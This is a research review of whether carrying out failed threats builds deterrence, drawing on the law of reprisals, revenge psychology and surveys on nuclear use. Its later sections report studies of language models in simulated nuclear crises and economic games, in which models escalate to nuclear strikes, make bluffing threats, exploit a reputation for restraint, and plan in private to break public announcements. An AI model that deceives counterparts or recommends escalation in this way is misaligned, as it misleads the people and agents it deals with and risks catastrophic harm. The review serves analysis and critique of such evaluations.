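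Ford, Harvey and colleagues (2021) published replies in *International Security*. Ford argues that the official statements Sagan and Weiner cited as evidence of a change of mind contained no legal views, and came before the American government had explained its objections. He adds that US Army legal handbooks have described the traditional doctrine in every edition published online since 2001. According to Ford, Sagan and Weiner then changed their argument and said that the United States had never properly objected.

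Ford's handbooks are good evidence that American military lawyers have not abandoned the doctrine, but weaker evidence of what the rest of the world regards as law, which decides whether a custom exists. Sagan and Weiner have better evidence on that question, but it is not conclusive. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded, after a detailed study of state practice, that a customary ban had not yet fully formed.

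American policy does not settle whether reprisals against civilians are allowed. Since 2013 the government has said that its nuclear plans must follow the law of war and that it "will not intentionally target civilian populations". Sagan and Weiner noted in 2021 that it had still not given up its claimed right to target them in reprisal. Ford thinks the policy statements don't cover reprisals, because reprisals become relevant only after an enemy has broken the law. He is probably right about the wording, but a promise not to target civilians is worth much less if it lapses as soon as the enemy targets civilians.

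Sagan and Weiner want the United States to renounce such reprisals explicitly. They argue that lawful strikes on an enemy's forces and military leaders would frighten a dictator more than killing his civilians would. Even if Ford is right about the law, the law does not support a president who wants to burn a city because its government deserves it. Ford says that acts that qualify as reprisals would be serious war crimes if a state committed them for other reasons.

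## Do people want retaliation for its effects or for revenge?

Under the law of reprisals, the same strike can be lawful or a war crime depending on why a state carries it out. A government that retaliates usually says it wants to prevent further attacks. Its ministers may believe this, but people can be wrong about their own motives. Psychologists have therefore studied whether people still punish someone when doing so could not prevent anything.

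### Punishment that the offender never discovers

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, created such a situation with a game for three players. Two players start with five Swiss francs each and can entrust the money to the third, the trustee, who receives two to six times the amount. The trustee then decides whether to return nothing, a quarter or a half to one of the two players, and a computer decides how much the other gets back. Finally, one of the first two players, the punisher, receives another five francs. He can keep this money or spend it to reduce the trustee's payoff by two francs for every franc spent.

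In the open version of the game, the trustee later learns whether the punisher punished him, but in the hidden version he never does. He can't work it out from his payment because he doesn't know how much money he originally received or how much the computer gave away. A trustee who doesn't know about his punishment can't learn to behave better, so hidden punishment has no deterrent effect. The punishers had to pass a quiz to show that they understood this.

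The 111 punishers, all young men, each played 54 games with different people. Even in the hidden games, they spent more to punish trustees who had returned nothing than to punish fair ones. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.74 in the hidden games and 0.99 in the open games; 0.8 conventionally counts as large. They punished less when the computer had chosen the unfair return, so they were not simply trying to reduce a richer player's winnings.

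The punishers did care whether the trustee found out, since they punished more often and more heavily in the open games. They may have wanted to teach him a lesson, but Crockett and colleagues note that the punishers may also have wanted to hurt his feelings. The difference between open and hidden punishment may therefore overstate how much they wanted to deter him.

Crockett and colleagues call the motive for hidden punishment retributive, but it could be either retribution or revenge in the senses used so far. The punisher may think that the trustee deserves to lose money, or may just want to get back at him. In some games, the trustee had decided how much to return to the other player, so the punisher was only a bystander to any cheating. Bystanders also punished unfair trustees in secret, although the evidence that they spent more on doing so was borderline. They had not been cheated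 themselves, which suggests that they thought the trustee deserved it. But victims spent more than bystanders did, and cheating one player is no worse than cheating the other, so revenge is the most likely explanation for the extra punishment.

Few punishers admitted to retributive motives. Afterwards, they rated the importance of retribution at 1.75 out of 5 on average, and deterrence at 3.06. Those who rated deterrence as more important tended to increase their spending on punishment more when the trustee would find out. But their ratings of retribution had almost no correlation (0.02) with how much they punished in secret. A minister's statement that a strike will restore deterrence is therefore weak evidence of why the minister wants it.

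The stakes in this game were tiny, and someone who would give up a franc to spite a cheat may not risk a war for the same reason. The experiment shows that the motive exists, but not how much people would sacrifice to satisfy it when many lives are at stake.

### What makes people choose a longer sentence

Another way to find out why people punish is to vary the facts of a crime and see which changes affect the sentence they choose. Someone who wants to deter crime should impose a heavier sentence when the crime is hard to detect, because potential offenders will discount a punishment they probably won't receive. They should also impose a heavier sentence when the case will be widely publicized, just as a defender concerned about its reputation has more reason to fight when later challengers will hear about it. Someone who only wants offenders to get what they deserve should ignore both facts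 and consider how wrong the act was.

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, first tested this on 336 Princeton students. Each read about one crime and recommended a punishment. The researchers varied what the offender deserved by changing the crime (embezzlement or illegal dumping of toxic waste) or an embezzler's motive (generous or selfish). They varied the need for deterrence by changing how easy the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get. The table shows the average recommended severity on a scale from 1 to 7.

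| | Offender deserves less | Offender deserves more |
|---|---|---|
| Less need for deterrence | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| More need for deterrence | 4.17 | 5.46 |

The punishments people chose depended heavily on what the offender deserved, which made roughly the difference between several months in jail and a little over a year. The need for deterrence had almost no effect.

The researchers then repeated the test on 329 students with stronger contrasts. The students noticed which crimes were hard to detect and which would get publicity, but this still did not affect their sentences. Afterwards, 96 of them sentenced the same offender twice more, once by what he deserved and once to deter others. The sentences based on what he deserved averaged 3.7, close to their original 3.8. The sentences meant to deter averaged 4.8, and students raised them whether or not the facts called for it, so they seem to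 have taken deterrence to mean simply a harsher sentence.

The least convincing result of this test is that students punished a toxic dumper more than an embezzler. A person who cared only about deterrence might do the same, because a serious crime is more worth preventing than a minor one. The better evidence is that students ignored detection and publicity, and that they were more lenient to an embezzler who had given the money to underpaid factory workers.

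In a third study, of 351 students, most said they supported both just deserts and deterrence. When Carlsmith and colleagues asked how much a company should spend on catching an embezzler and on preventing similar crimes, the students gave prevention the higher priority. So people want to prevent future crimes, but they don't seem to set an individual offender's sentence to achieve that.

Princeton students are not typical of the public, but other research has found similar results. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found in nationally representative samples that people support laws based on deterrence in the abstract but reject their consequences. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) found that people gave longer sentences for more serious offences but not for a higher risk of reoffending. These people were all judging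 strangers who had done nothing to them, so their sentences probably reflect a belief that offenders deserve punishment more than a wish for revenge.

Carlsmith and colleagues also describe earlier research on supporters of the death penalty, who most often say they favour it because it deters murder. They continued to support it when researchers gave them compelling evidence that it doesn't. Anyone who wants to carry out a failed threat for the sake of credibility could test himself in the same way, by asking whether he would still want to if he learned that no other government would be impressed.

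### Why an attacker might expect revenge

A wish for revenge could help explain why anyone believes a threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker who expected its victim to calculate coldly might expect no retaliation, yet governments seem to take such threats seriously. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, argue that they do so because everyone expects the survivors of a nuclear attack to want revenge and to take it. People expect this, on their account, because everyone knows what it is like to want to hurt someone who has killed people they love.

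On this account, the desire for revenge evolved because it deterred attacks. In small groups of hunter-gatherers, people left a man alone if they knew he would avenge an injury whatever the harm to himself. The avenger doesn't need to be thinking about deterrence, just as a baby can prefer sugar water without knowing about calories. The desire deters better if he isn't thinking about it, because an opponent can't hope that he will consider the consequences and change his mind.

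McDermott and colleagues distinguish revenge from *negative reciprocity*, a measured response meant to change the other side's behaviour. They associate negative reciprocity with anger and limited war, and revenge with hatred and all-out war. An angry person may be satisfied when the offender admits he was wrong, but a vengeful person wants him to suffer. McDermott and colleagues cite an experiment by Halperin and others on the Arab–Israeli conflict, in which making people angry increased their support for compromise while making them feel hatred reduced it.

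The theory would also explain why it is hard to threaten war convincingly on an ally's behalf, because people feel less hatred towards those who attack somebody else. McDermott and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why states station small numbers of their own troops in allied countries. These troops may be far too weak to stop an invasion, but if the invader killed them, people at home would want revenge.

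Their evidence comes from other people's research and varies in quality. Chimpanzees and bonobos retaliate too, which suggests that the tendency is old, but a chimpanzee hitting back is very different from a president ordering a nuclear strike. Brain scans have shown activity in areas linked to reward when people punish someone who cheated them. Crockett and colleagues point out that the same areas respond when people anticipate distant benefits, and sometimes when they experience something unpleasant. The scans therefore can't establish that people enjoy revenge for its own sake, and the hidden punishments are better evidence that they want it.

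Nobody has evidence of what leaders would do after a nuclear attack on their country. McDermott and colleagues say that few people doubt there would be retaliation, but Denis Healey, who might have had to decide for Britain, said he would not have fired. McDermott and colleagues also consider devices like the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", which was meant to make retaliation automatic, psychologically unnecessary. The Soviet government evidently did not think it could rely on human nature alone, although it may have worried more that its leaders would be killed before they could order retaliation than that they would be unwilling to order it.

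The prospect of revenge can deter an attack even if revenge is uncertain. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 by attacking and lose 500 if its victim retaliated. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is more than 4 per cent. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) argue that leaders differ in how well they control their emotions, and that an opponent who can't tell how a particular leader will react to a humiliation has reason to be careful. This seems more plausible than the claim that everyone has an irresistible instinct for revenge. It also means that the emotions that deter an attack could turn an accident into a war, because a frightened or angry leader may overreact.

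It is therefore plausible that the prospect of revenge helps to deter attacks, but the evidence is indirect. Nuclear states may have avoided attacking each other for other reasons, including uncertainty about what would happen, as Lewis suggested with his tiger example.

### What Americans say about nuclear strikes

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war that Iran had started. The United States would win on the ground, but the president could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Iran had not used a nuclear weapon or ignored a nuclear threat, so the scenario tests support for using nuclear weapons first, not for carrying out a threat that has failed. It still tests whether people want to kill an attacker's civilians, and why.

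The estimates of deaths varied between respondents. When the story gave no estimate of American deaths in the ground war, about 14 per cent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, compared with 50 per cent when the estimate was 40,000. The same change raised support for a strike that would kill 2 million civilians from 15 to 36 per cent.

The researchers also measured how punitive respondents were by counting how many of eight attitudes they held. Some were plainly about punishment, such as support for the death penalty, belief in Hell and agreement that "some people deserve to suffer". Others were about abortion, gun ownership, closing the southern border, Confederate monuments and the need for a mighty leader. The table shows support for the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians.

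| Punitive attitudes held | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9.9% | 23.1% (of only 13 people) |
| 2 to 4 | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| 5 to 8 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Everyone | 20.6% | 43.5% |

Republicans supported the strike twice as often as Democrats, but the gap nearly disappears among people with similar scores on the punitiveness index. Slovic and colleagues conclude that punitiveness explains most of the difference between the parties. Their index is a rough measure, though. They accept that it overlaps with authoritarianism and traditional moral views, and it includes belief in gun rights, which is not obviously a belief in punishment.

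Even among the most punitive respondents, no more than 20 per cent wanted a nuclear strike when the story did not mention American deaths. Most of those who supported one in other versions seem to have done so at least partly to save American troops, and not simply as an excuse to kill Iranians.

A later question gives clearer evidence about revenge. It let all respondents choose between the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and the strike that would kill 2 million. The larger strike would save no more Americans than the smaller one, so, like hidden punishment, it would do more harm for no stated benefit. Between 4 and 5 per cent chose the larger strike, including 45 people who had chosen the smaller one when it was the only strike offered. Some may have thought that the larger strike would end the war more surely, but many wrote about their anger and their desire to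 punish Iran.

This question also had the less expected effect of increasing overall support for a strike. Among respondents first offered only the ground war and the larger strike, 28 per cent chose the strike. When the smaller strike was added, 40 per cent of them chose one of the two strikes. Several said that killing 100,000 people seemed acceptable compared with killing 2 million. A president might likewise find a limited strike on a city more acceptable if an adviser listed it beside a massive one.

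Respondents also explained this choice in their own words. Researchers used software that groups texts by the words that occur together, and found ten themes in 2,422 of the explanations. Payback was the main theme for 8 per cent of these respondents, of whom 55 per cent chose the smaller nuclear strike and 27 per cent the larger one. Another 14 per cent mainly argued that American lives were worth more, and nearly all of them chose a nuclear strike. The two most common themes were that it is wrong to kill innocent people and that one nuclear attack invites others. Each was the main theme for about 23 per cent, and almost everyone in both groups chose the ground war.

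The 8 per cent is a poor estimate of how many people wanted revenge. Some respondents who wrote about payback also wanted to teach other countries not to provoke the United States, which is a forward-looking reason. But the punishers in Crockett and colleagues' study rarely admitted to a retributive motive, even when they had just acted on one, so some respondents who wrote about saving troops may also have wanted revenge.

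### A president who does not follow through

A leader might carry out a failed threat without wanting revenge, because voters would punish him for breaking his word. In 2000, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned of a "commitment trap" for American presidents who try to deter chemical or biological attacks by hinting at a nuclear response. If the attack came anyway, a president might feel bound to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation at home and abroad.

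Researchers later tested the domestic half of this argument on 1,001 Americans, who read about a fictional President Smith. Smith had learned that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. In one version he made no threat. In another he promised an "overwhelming and devastating" response and said that all military options were on the table. In a third he explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith responded with either a nuclear or a conventional strike, and participants said whether they approved of how he handled the crisis.

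When Smith responded conventionally, participants approved of him about as much after a vague threat as after no threat, but significantly less if he had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. So voters penalise a president for not carrying out a threat, but only if the threat was explicit. A follow-up survey suggested that participants had not missed the nuclear hint in the vague threat, since its respondents thought nuclear use about equally likely after either threat.

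If Smith had made the vague threat, using nuclear weapons lowered his approval more than not using them did. Neither threat made participants more likely to want a nuclear strike themselves. Some of them evidently disliked the broken promise but did not wish he had kept it. A president who destroyed a city because the public expected him to keep his word could be misreading what the public wanted.

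However, Smith used military force in every version, so the experiment compares two kinds of retaliation and does not show how voters would treat a president who did nothing. It also can't establish what foreign governments would conclude, or whether a real president would know that the public was so forgiving. A president who didn't know this could still feel trapped into carrying out the threat.

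### Whether the wish for revenge can justify retaliation

There is good evidence that people want revenge, at least when they give up little to get it. It is plausible that attackers expect revenge and that this expectation helps deter them. But even if all of this is true, it does not follow that a defender should take revenge once deterrence has failed.

Satisfaction from revenge would count as a benefit to the defender's citizens, but they may not feel any. McDermott and colleagues cite studies in which most people expected to feel better after retaliating but felt worse.

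Wanting revenge on people is not evidence that they deserve it either, and it can mislead those who want it about who is guilty. McDermott and colleagues report that groups seeking revenge tend to hold every member of the enemy group responsible for what a few members did. Someone who thinks this way will find it easy to believe that a whole city is guilty.

Fear of revenge can protect the defender only before an attack, and the evolutionary theory does not change this. A desire that helped our ancestors on average can still lead people to act pointlessly in particular cases, and McDermott and colleagues accept that revenge may often look counterproductive in any single instance. For example, the punishers in Crockett and colleagues' study paid to hurt people who would never find out.

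If leaders suppressed the desire for revenge whenever acting on it was pointless, attackers might eventually notice and stop fearing it, but this is the argument from reputation again. Observers who expect revenge because they think all human beings want it will learn little from one more act of revenge. Restraint might surprise them more, but they would still have to guess whether the next leader they provoked would be as calm.

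## How do AI models treat threats and reputation in simulated conflicts?

Researchers have recently begun asking language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to make decisions about nuclear war in simulated conflicts. A model can play a national leader many times and write down its private reasoning before each move, a record historians rarely have for real leaders. It's doubtful that these simulations reveal anything about people, but governments may use these systems for advice in a crisis, so it's worth knowing how they treat threats.

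Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. One player led a state with more nuclear weapons, and the other a state with a larger army.

On every turn, each player judged how credible its opponent was and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, could add a conditional threat, and chose an action, which could differ from its stated intention. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, through diplomatic protests and conventional war, to destroying the enemy's capital and cities. Both players moved at once, and whichever escalated further gained territory. A large enough lead won the game outright.

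A player saw its opponent's announcement only on the next turn, along with the action the opponent had actually taken. The announcements therefore added to the opponent's record, but they came too late to warn of the actions they accompanied.

### What followed a nuclear threat

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about equally often (72 and 75 per cent of the time), but they departed from their announcements in different ways. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but once it moved into the range that includes nuclear threats, it usually went further than it had announced. When GPT-5.2 departed from its announcements, it tended to do less. It also issued many conditional threats that it did not back up. In one game against Claude, GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond with "appropriate measures" if Claude advanced further or used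 nuclear weapons. Claude used a nuclear weapon that same turn, while GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude had noticed GPT-5.2 retreating from a nuclear threat three turns earlier, took this as proof that GPT-5.2 lacked resolve, and went on to win.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent de-escalate. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, the lowest being an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. They did so after 18 per cent of actions at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning one on a battlefield target. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), wrongly gives 25 per cent for tactical strikes, and an appendix to the paper counts only 28 actions at that level, with four de-escalations, or 14 per cent. These rates are low, but Payne gives no rate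 for conventional moves, which may have led to de-escalation even less often.

According to Payne, the few successes of deterrence came from players that had already shown they would act on their threats. Whether this is good evidence for building a reputation also depends on how often such players failed, and the appendix suggests that they usually did. Payne describes all 28 actions there as uses of nuclear weapons, so in each case the player had just shown that it would act, yet 24 of the actions brought no retreat.

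GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. Claude made only 34, and opponents de-escalated after 29 per cent. Claude appears to have gained almost nothing from its better record, but with so few threats, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 46 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the threats came from the same games.

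Payne's measure also works poorly for deterrent threats. Suppose GPT-5.2 warns that it will strike if its opponent takes another town, and the opponent stays where it is. The threat may have succeeded, but Payne counts it as a failure because the opponent did not de-escalate.

Payne reports that the players explicitly considered whether an opponent had acted on earlier threats, and that they learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats. As in the survey of Chinese attitudes to Taiwan, a change in observers' beliefs about resolve did not clearly change their behavior.

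Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No player ever chose one, even when losing badly. The closest any player came was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that the models may have regarded any concession as disastrous for their reputations, or that their training makes it easier to escalate than to give in. A simpler explanation is that the game awarded victory for territory and ended with the crisis, so a player that made a concession could not benefit from the peace that followed.

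### When the record misled opponents

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline, set between 12 and 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight deadline games. With a deadline, its average action rose from just below a full conventional assault to slightly beyond moving nuclear weapons to the front.

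GPT-5.2's opponents often did not predict this. The table shows four deadline games in which they relied on what it had done in earlier turns.

| Game | What the opponent noticed | What it predicted | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource race, against Claude | Five turns of doing exactly what it announced | A conventional assault | A tactical nuclear strike |
| Standoff, against Claude | A nuclear threat it had not carried out | A nuclear demonstration | A threat to destroy cities |
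| Regime survival, against Gemini | Repeated gaps between words and actions | All-out conventional war | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| First-strike crisis, against Gemini | Repeated "crying wolf" | A nuclear threat | A final warning before a strategic strike |

In the resource race, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and noted that there was "no future turn to recover". It acknowledged that using a nuclear weapon might bring retaliation, but treated defeat as certain otherwise. Restraint had kept its options open on earlier turns but now guaranteed that it would lose, so GPT-5.2 had not simply become aggressive.

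Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. In the regime survival game, GPT-5.2 truthfully announced the level of attack it was about to choose, but Gemini could not see the announcement in time. Gemini was surprised because it expected the earlier pattern to continue.

Claude and Gemini paid close attention to their opponent's bluffs and might have done better to ignore them. Press found almost the reverse in the archives, which showed that American officials ignored four years of Soviet bluffs over Berlin. Both models knew about the deadline, and thinking about what GPT-5.2 now stood to lose would have given them good reason to expect escalation. Claude even considered that "desperation may override those constraints", but still forecast too mild a response.

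The games do not clearly support current calculus, however, because under that theory observers should consider power as well as interests. In the regime survival game, Gemini also expected fear of its "95% nuclear superiority" to hold GPT-5.2 back. Press attributes this kind of reasoning to leaders, and it was wrong too. When a player is weak but desperate, power and interests suggest opposite predictions, and the observer has to decide which matters more.

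Past conduct still has some use despite these failures. Payne found that models predicted each other fairly well in open-ended games, where their incentives changed less. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible 67 per cent of the time in deadline games, compared with 43 per cent in open-ended ones, so their ratings reflected its change in behaviour, though sometimes too late. GPT-5.2 stopped holding back when it had no later turns to protect, much as a weak defender stops fighting near the end of the chain-store game.

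### How much the design decided

Payne's players discussed reputation far more than the leaders in Press's archives did, but the software prompted them to. Every turn, it showed each player the opponent's last five announcements and actions and marked whether they matched. It displayed serious breaches for longer. It then required the player to rate the opponent's credibility before choosing an action. Other experimenters also specify reputations in advance. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests how AI negotiators respond to threats, and some of its prompts describe an airline making a threat as having a long history of keeping its word.

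Some of Payne's scenarios also presented as fact that backing down in one crisis invites challenges elsewhere, which Press, Mercer and Hopf dispute. In one scenario, three allies had warned that they would reconsider their security commitments if the player backed down, and weakness would "embolden similar challenges across multiple theaters". In another, a declining power that backed down would face a cascade of challenges around the world. When Claude wrote in that scenario that "every rival worldwide" would notice if it backed down, it was largely repeating its briefing. We can't tell from its reasoning whether a model would have reached this conclusion without that briefing.

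The rules also favoured action over threats. A threat to destroy cities scored lower until a player had used a nuclear weapon. More importantly, escalating beyond the opponent always gained territory, so carrying out a threat had a benefit unrelated to reputation or retribution. No player ever faced the submarine captain's choice of whether to destroy or spare cities when there is nothing left to win.

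Chance also affected the players' reputations. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more escalatory one. The critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict. Accidents caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. They also distorted the players' records, because opponents saw the action but not that it was an accident. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, and no player ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

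Payne's claim that mutual credibility can speed up escalation rests on very little evidence, because each model played itself only once. Two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, crossed the nuclear threshold by the fourth turn and finished on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Claude was credibly aggressive and GPT-5.2 credibly restrained, so the outcomes may have depended on what each player expected the other to do, though they may also have been luck.

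Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings. A critical blog post, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, adds that he did not test different wordings of the prompts or have people play the same games. Without human players, we can't say whether the models gave reputation more weight than officials would with the same briefing and record.

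In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models, not about human conflict. They explain the models' behaviour by the writings on nuclear strategy from which models learn, which are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private, where models are less likely to learn of them. If this explanation is right, models may give weight to credibility because they learned to from Schelling and his successors, in which case their behaviour is not independent evidence that Schelling was right.

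The players' instructions may matter as much as their training. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game between two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. AI players that set their own aims avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms, players turned to nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players invent their moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that nobody should use such wargames to guide policy without an auditable case that the games are safe, and that for now they are best used to test the AI systems.

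### Other tests of whether models follow through

Payne had found similar differences between models in a tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in 2025. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The tournament involved nearly 32,000 decisions, each much simpler than those in the nuclear games. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who cheated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents, and Claude adapted flexibly. Because retaliation can make a cheat cooperate in later rounds, Gemini's behavior does not show whether it would punish an opponent when it had nothing to gain.

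Newer models have since replaced all three used in the nuclear games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini. They described 76 crises and asked each model whether the state it was advising should hold back, threaten conventional or nuclear force, or use it. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 per cent of the answers were nuclear threats, but fewer than 2 per cent were nuclear strikes.

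The models were therefore much more likely to threaten than to strike. The benchmark can't show whether they were bluffing, because each crisis ended after a single answer and no model had to decide what to do once its threat had failed. It does give limited support to the idea that higher stakes change GPT-5.2's behaviour. When Jensen and colleagues added that the state's survival was in danger and brought up the option of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or strikes 4.2 percentage points more often. The change was in the same direction as in Payne's deadline games, but much smaller.

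Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is a strong reason not to draw conclusions about a model from a single game. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. The same paper points out that all of Payne's games were in English.

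*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models keep their word. Groups of five models played six economic games for ten rounds each. In every round, each player wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, saw the others' announcements and then acted. The announcements were not threats, but players could see a record of the announcements that others had broken.

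How often models broke their announcements varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke one in a game where everyone's reward depended on the player who made the least effort, but it broke 62 per cent in a game where one player had to pay a cost to save the group. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15 to 97 per cent. In the games where models broke announcements most often, their private plans usually showed that they had intended to do so from the start. A model's record in one kind of game is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in another. GPT-5.2's opponents made the mistake of relying on its earlier record as the deadline approached.

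An observer who counted only broken announcements could consider two models equally untrustworthy even when their behavior had opposite effects in the same game. In one game, players split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts everyone to order an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both broke almost all of their announcements. The GPT-5.2 players ordered expensive meals, and all ended up worse off. The Llama players announced that they would order expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and all did better.

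When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. This gave some players an advantage that lasted all ten rounds, even though everyone could see who had kept their word.

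## Would a reputation for punishing serve AI agents that deal with many others?

In Payne's games, each model faced a single opponent, and the game ended with the crisis. A state may face only one or two serious challenges in a generation, so punishing one attacker is worthwhile only if it considerably changes a later decision. An AI agent that buys supplies for a company might deal with thousands of sellers in a year, many of them AI agents too, so a much smaller effect on each later encounter could make punishment worthwhile.

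### Ten thousand suppliers

Suppose a purchasing agent has warned its suppliers that it will go to arbitration against any that cheats it. One supplier cheats anyway, and the agent loses $20. Arbitration would lead to a fine for the supplier, but would cost the agent $50 more than it could recover. Over the next year, the agent will deal once with each of 10,000 other suppliers. Five per cent of them will find out whether it went to arbitration, and each of those will be one percentage point less likely to cheat the agent if it did.

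That makes 500 observers and five fewer cheats, so the agent spends $50 to save $100. In general, punishing once pays if

*N* × *s* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *N* is the number of later counterparts, *s* is the share who find out, *d* is the drop in each observer's chance of cheating, *L* is the loss from one cheat and *C* is the cost of punishing. With only one later supplier, no drop could be large enough, because punishing costs more than the cheat it might prevent. With 10,000, a drop of half a percentage point per observer breaks even.

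However, an agent that meets more suppliers will also have more failed threats to carry out. Suppose 3 per cent of suppliers cheat an agent that never punishes, and 2 per cent cheat one known to always punish. Over 10,000 deals, the reputation prevents 100 cheats, which saves $2,000, but 200 suppliers still cheat, and punishing them costs $10,000. Dealing with more suppliers doesn't change this comparison because the savings and costs grow in proportion. Always punishing saves money overall only if it prevents more than *C*/*L* cheats, here 2.5, for each one the agent has to punish. In this example, the rate of cheating would have to fall from 3 per cent to below about 0.86 per cent.

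The first punishment can therefore be profitable even though the policy of punishing every cheat loses money, because it shows 500 suppliers that the agent punishes cheats. By the hundredth punishment, almost all of them already know. The agent would do best to punish a few cheats conspicuously and quietly let the others go, but a complete public record would reveal that it had been selective.

The result also depends on how observers make up their minds:

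| How the other suppliers judge the agent | Cheats prevented by punishing once | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| All consider its record | 5 | $50 |
| One in ten considers its record, and the rest its present interests | 0.5 | −$40 |
| All can read its policy | 0 | −$50 |

In the second row, most suppliers reason as Press says leaders do. They ask whether the agent has an interest in spending $50 over a $20 loss, conclude that it doesn't, and ignore what it did last time.

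### If others can read the policy

A supplier wouldn't need the agent's record if it could read the agent's code, or test a copy of the agent by cheating it in a thousand simulations. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for preventing destructive conflict between AI systems, discusses a simple program that uses this kind of transparency in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The program reads the other player's code, cooperates if that code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither could do better by submitting a different one. The threat to defect works even if neither player has ever carried one out. However, the program would also defect against a program that differed from it by a single comma.

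The purchasing agent could likewise publish a policy of punishing every cheat. If suppliers can check that the policy is genuine, the agent doesn't need to demonstrate its resolve by punishing one more of them. But suppliers may also learn things the agent would prefer to hide. For example, if it ignores losses below $15, a supplier who reads the policy can safely cheat it of $14.

After a supplier cheats, though, the owner may want to stop the agent from wasting $50 on punishment. If the owner can do that, suppliers have to predict the owner's behavior as well as the code's, so the owner's past conduct becomes relevant again. Clifton describes a similar problem for two robots that can read each other's programs but can't verify that a program's output controls which button the robot presses. Carrying out a threat would help show suppliers that the agent's code controls what it does. Letting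 them check that its ordinary transactions match its code might show this more cheaply.

Testing a language model is more realistic than reading it, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and not from a list of rules. A few tests would not be enough, since models in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues often gave different answers to the same question. Clifton points out that an AI agent also lacks the involuntary signs of anger that can make a person's threat believable. If others can't test the agent thoroughly, they may therefore have little besides its record by which to judge its threats.

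### Copies, resets and new versions

A record is useful only if observers know whom it describes. On trading sites such as eBay, a seller with bad ratings can leave and return under another name. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory, explains that these "cheap pseudonyms" prevent a trader's prospects from falling below a newcomer's. Traders can discourage name changes by giving newcomers worse terms. A defender that has backed down could also change its name. In the chain-store model, a single retreat permanently destroys a defender's reputation, but a defender that could easily take a new name would lose only what it gives up by starting again.

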